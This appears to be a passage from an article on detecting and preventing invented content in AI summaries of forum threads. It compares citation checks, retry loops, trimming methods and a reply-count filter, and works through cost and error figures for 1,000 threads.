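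When a thread has no replies, the software will reject the false line if it recognises it as a claim of discussion, because the model can cite only the opening post, which has one author. A second post that the model invents or takes from a neighbouring thread fails the first test.

These rules can't check what the posts mean. If maria_k replied that she had the same problem, a summary could cite her post and claim that she had recommended rebuilding all posts. The post exists and maria_k wrote it, so only a reader or a model that compares the summary with the post will find the error. The rules would also miss the exaggerated role that ToddZ complained about.

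In Barali and Paudel's results, checking only that the text occurred in the source would have missed about 47% of the extra items that models added when given a minimum number. One such item, "Thanks, Alan", was a real line from the email but not a request.

Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature, already links its quotations to individual comments. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) examined 30,000 of its answers. They place the quotations within a narrator's account of the comments, which uses words such as "I" and "my" far less often. Readers can follow a link to the original comment, but the surrounding prose can still make one person's experience look like general advice.

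Sending a summary that breaks a rule back to the model with the error message can make matters worse. When Barali and Paudel sent lists that were too short back to the models with only the validation error, the share of lists with too many items rose from 10% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14% to 78% for Kimi K3. A model told that its summary needs a second author might likewise cite any second post it can find. It's safer to discard the summary and print the thread's title and reply count.

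### Removing suspect lines

Deleting part of a summary is less drastic than rejecting all of it. Belem and colleagues tested simple ways to do this on lists of facts that models had drawn from two documents. In their introduction, they report that five methods cut hallucinated content by up to 7 percentage points and lost up to 6% of the relevant content. In their detailed results, they describe four basic methods, with some variants, and the largest changes are a 6.1-point reduction in hallucinated content and an 8.6-point loss of relevant facts.

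Both extremes come from GPT-4o's summaries of news articles:

| Method | Reduction in hallucinated content | Loss of relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first five points | 6.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Remove points that a model judges off topic | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| The same, but keep a point only if the model is at least 80% sure that it is on topic | 1.9 | 8.6 |
| Remove points that only restate the topic | 0.3 | 3.1 |
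| Remove repeated points | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Cutting the list after five points worked best and needed no model. It helped because errors were more common towards the end of the summaries. The methods that used GPT-4o mini to judge each point removed more good content than bad in several cases, possibly because that model judged these texts poorly.

Hallucinated content in this study included true but generic remarks, so the table doesn't show how many inventions each method removed. None of the methods is well suited to an unanswered thread. "Some options were discussed" is on topic, doesn't repeat anything, and may be the only sentence in the entry. Shortening a long summary could remove a concluding remark such as "no definitive solution" but would leave an invented discussion at the beginning.

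### A comparison on 1,000 threads

An example shows how a checker compares with a filter. All the starting figures are assumptions. A forum summarises 1,000 threads, of which 300 have no replies. The model invents a discussion in 120 of those 300, and its other 880 summaries are sound. A checker catches 80% of the false summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones:

```
false summaries missed  = 120 × 20% = 24
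sound summaries flagged = 880 × 5%  = 44
```

The checker flags 140 summaries, and almost a third of them are sound. The reply-count filter avoids both kinds of error here because it keeps the 300 unanswered threads from reaching the model.

| Method | False summaries published | Sound summaries flagged | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 120 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Checker, one call per summary | 24 | 44 | 2,000 |
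| Checker, claim by claim | 24 | 44 | 5,000 |
| Reply-count filter | 0 | 0 | 700 |

The claim-by-claim figure assumes one call to write each summary, one to split it into claims and three to test them. If the forum wants the model to restate each unanswered question in a sentence, the filter needs 1,000 calls instead of 700, and the model could make mistakes in those sentences.

The assumed checker is better than the ones in the benchmarks. With GauntletScore's rates for meetings, it would miss about 33 false summaries and flag about 105 sound ones. Those rates also apply to single claims, whereas a summary usually contains several. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims, independently of one another, the risk for a summary with three claims is

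```
1 − 0.95³ = about 14%
```

It would then flag about 126 of the 880 sound summaries. But the checker has two chances to catch a summary with two false claims, so it could miss fewer than 24 false summaries.

The example favours the filter because every error is in an unanswered thread. Suppose 70 of the 700 summaries of answered threads also contain an error. This rate is plausible, since Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising supplied documents. The filter would let all 70 through. A checker run after the filter, again catching 80% of errors and wrongly flagging 5% of sound summaries, would catch 56, miss 14 and flag about 32 sound summaries. With one call per check, using both would take 1,400 calls, compared with 2,000 for the checker alone.
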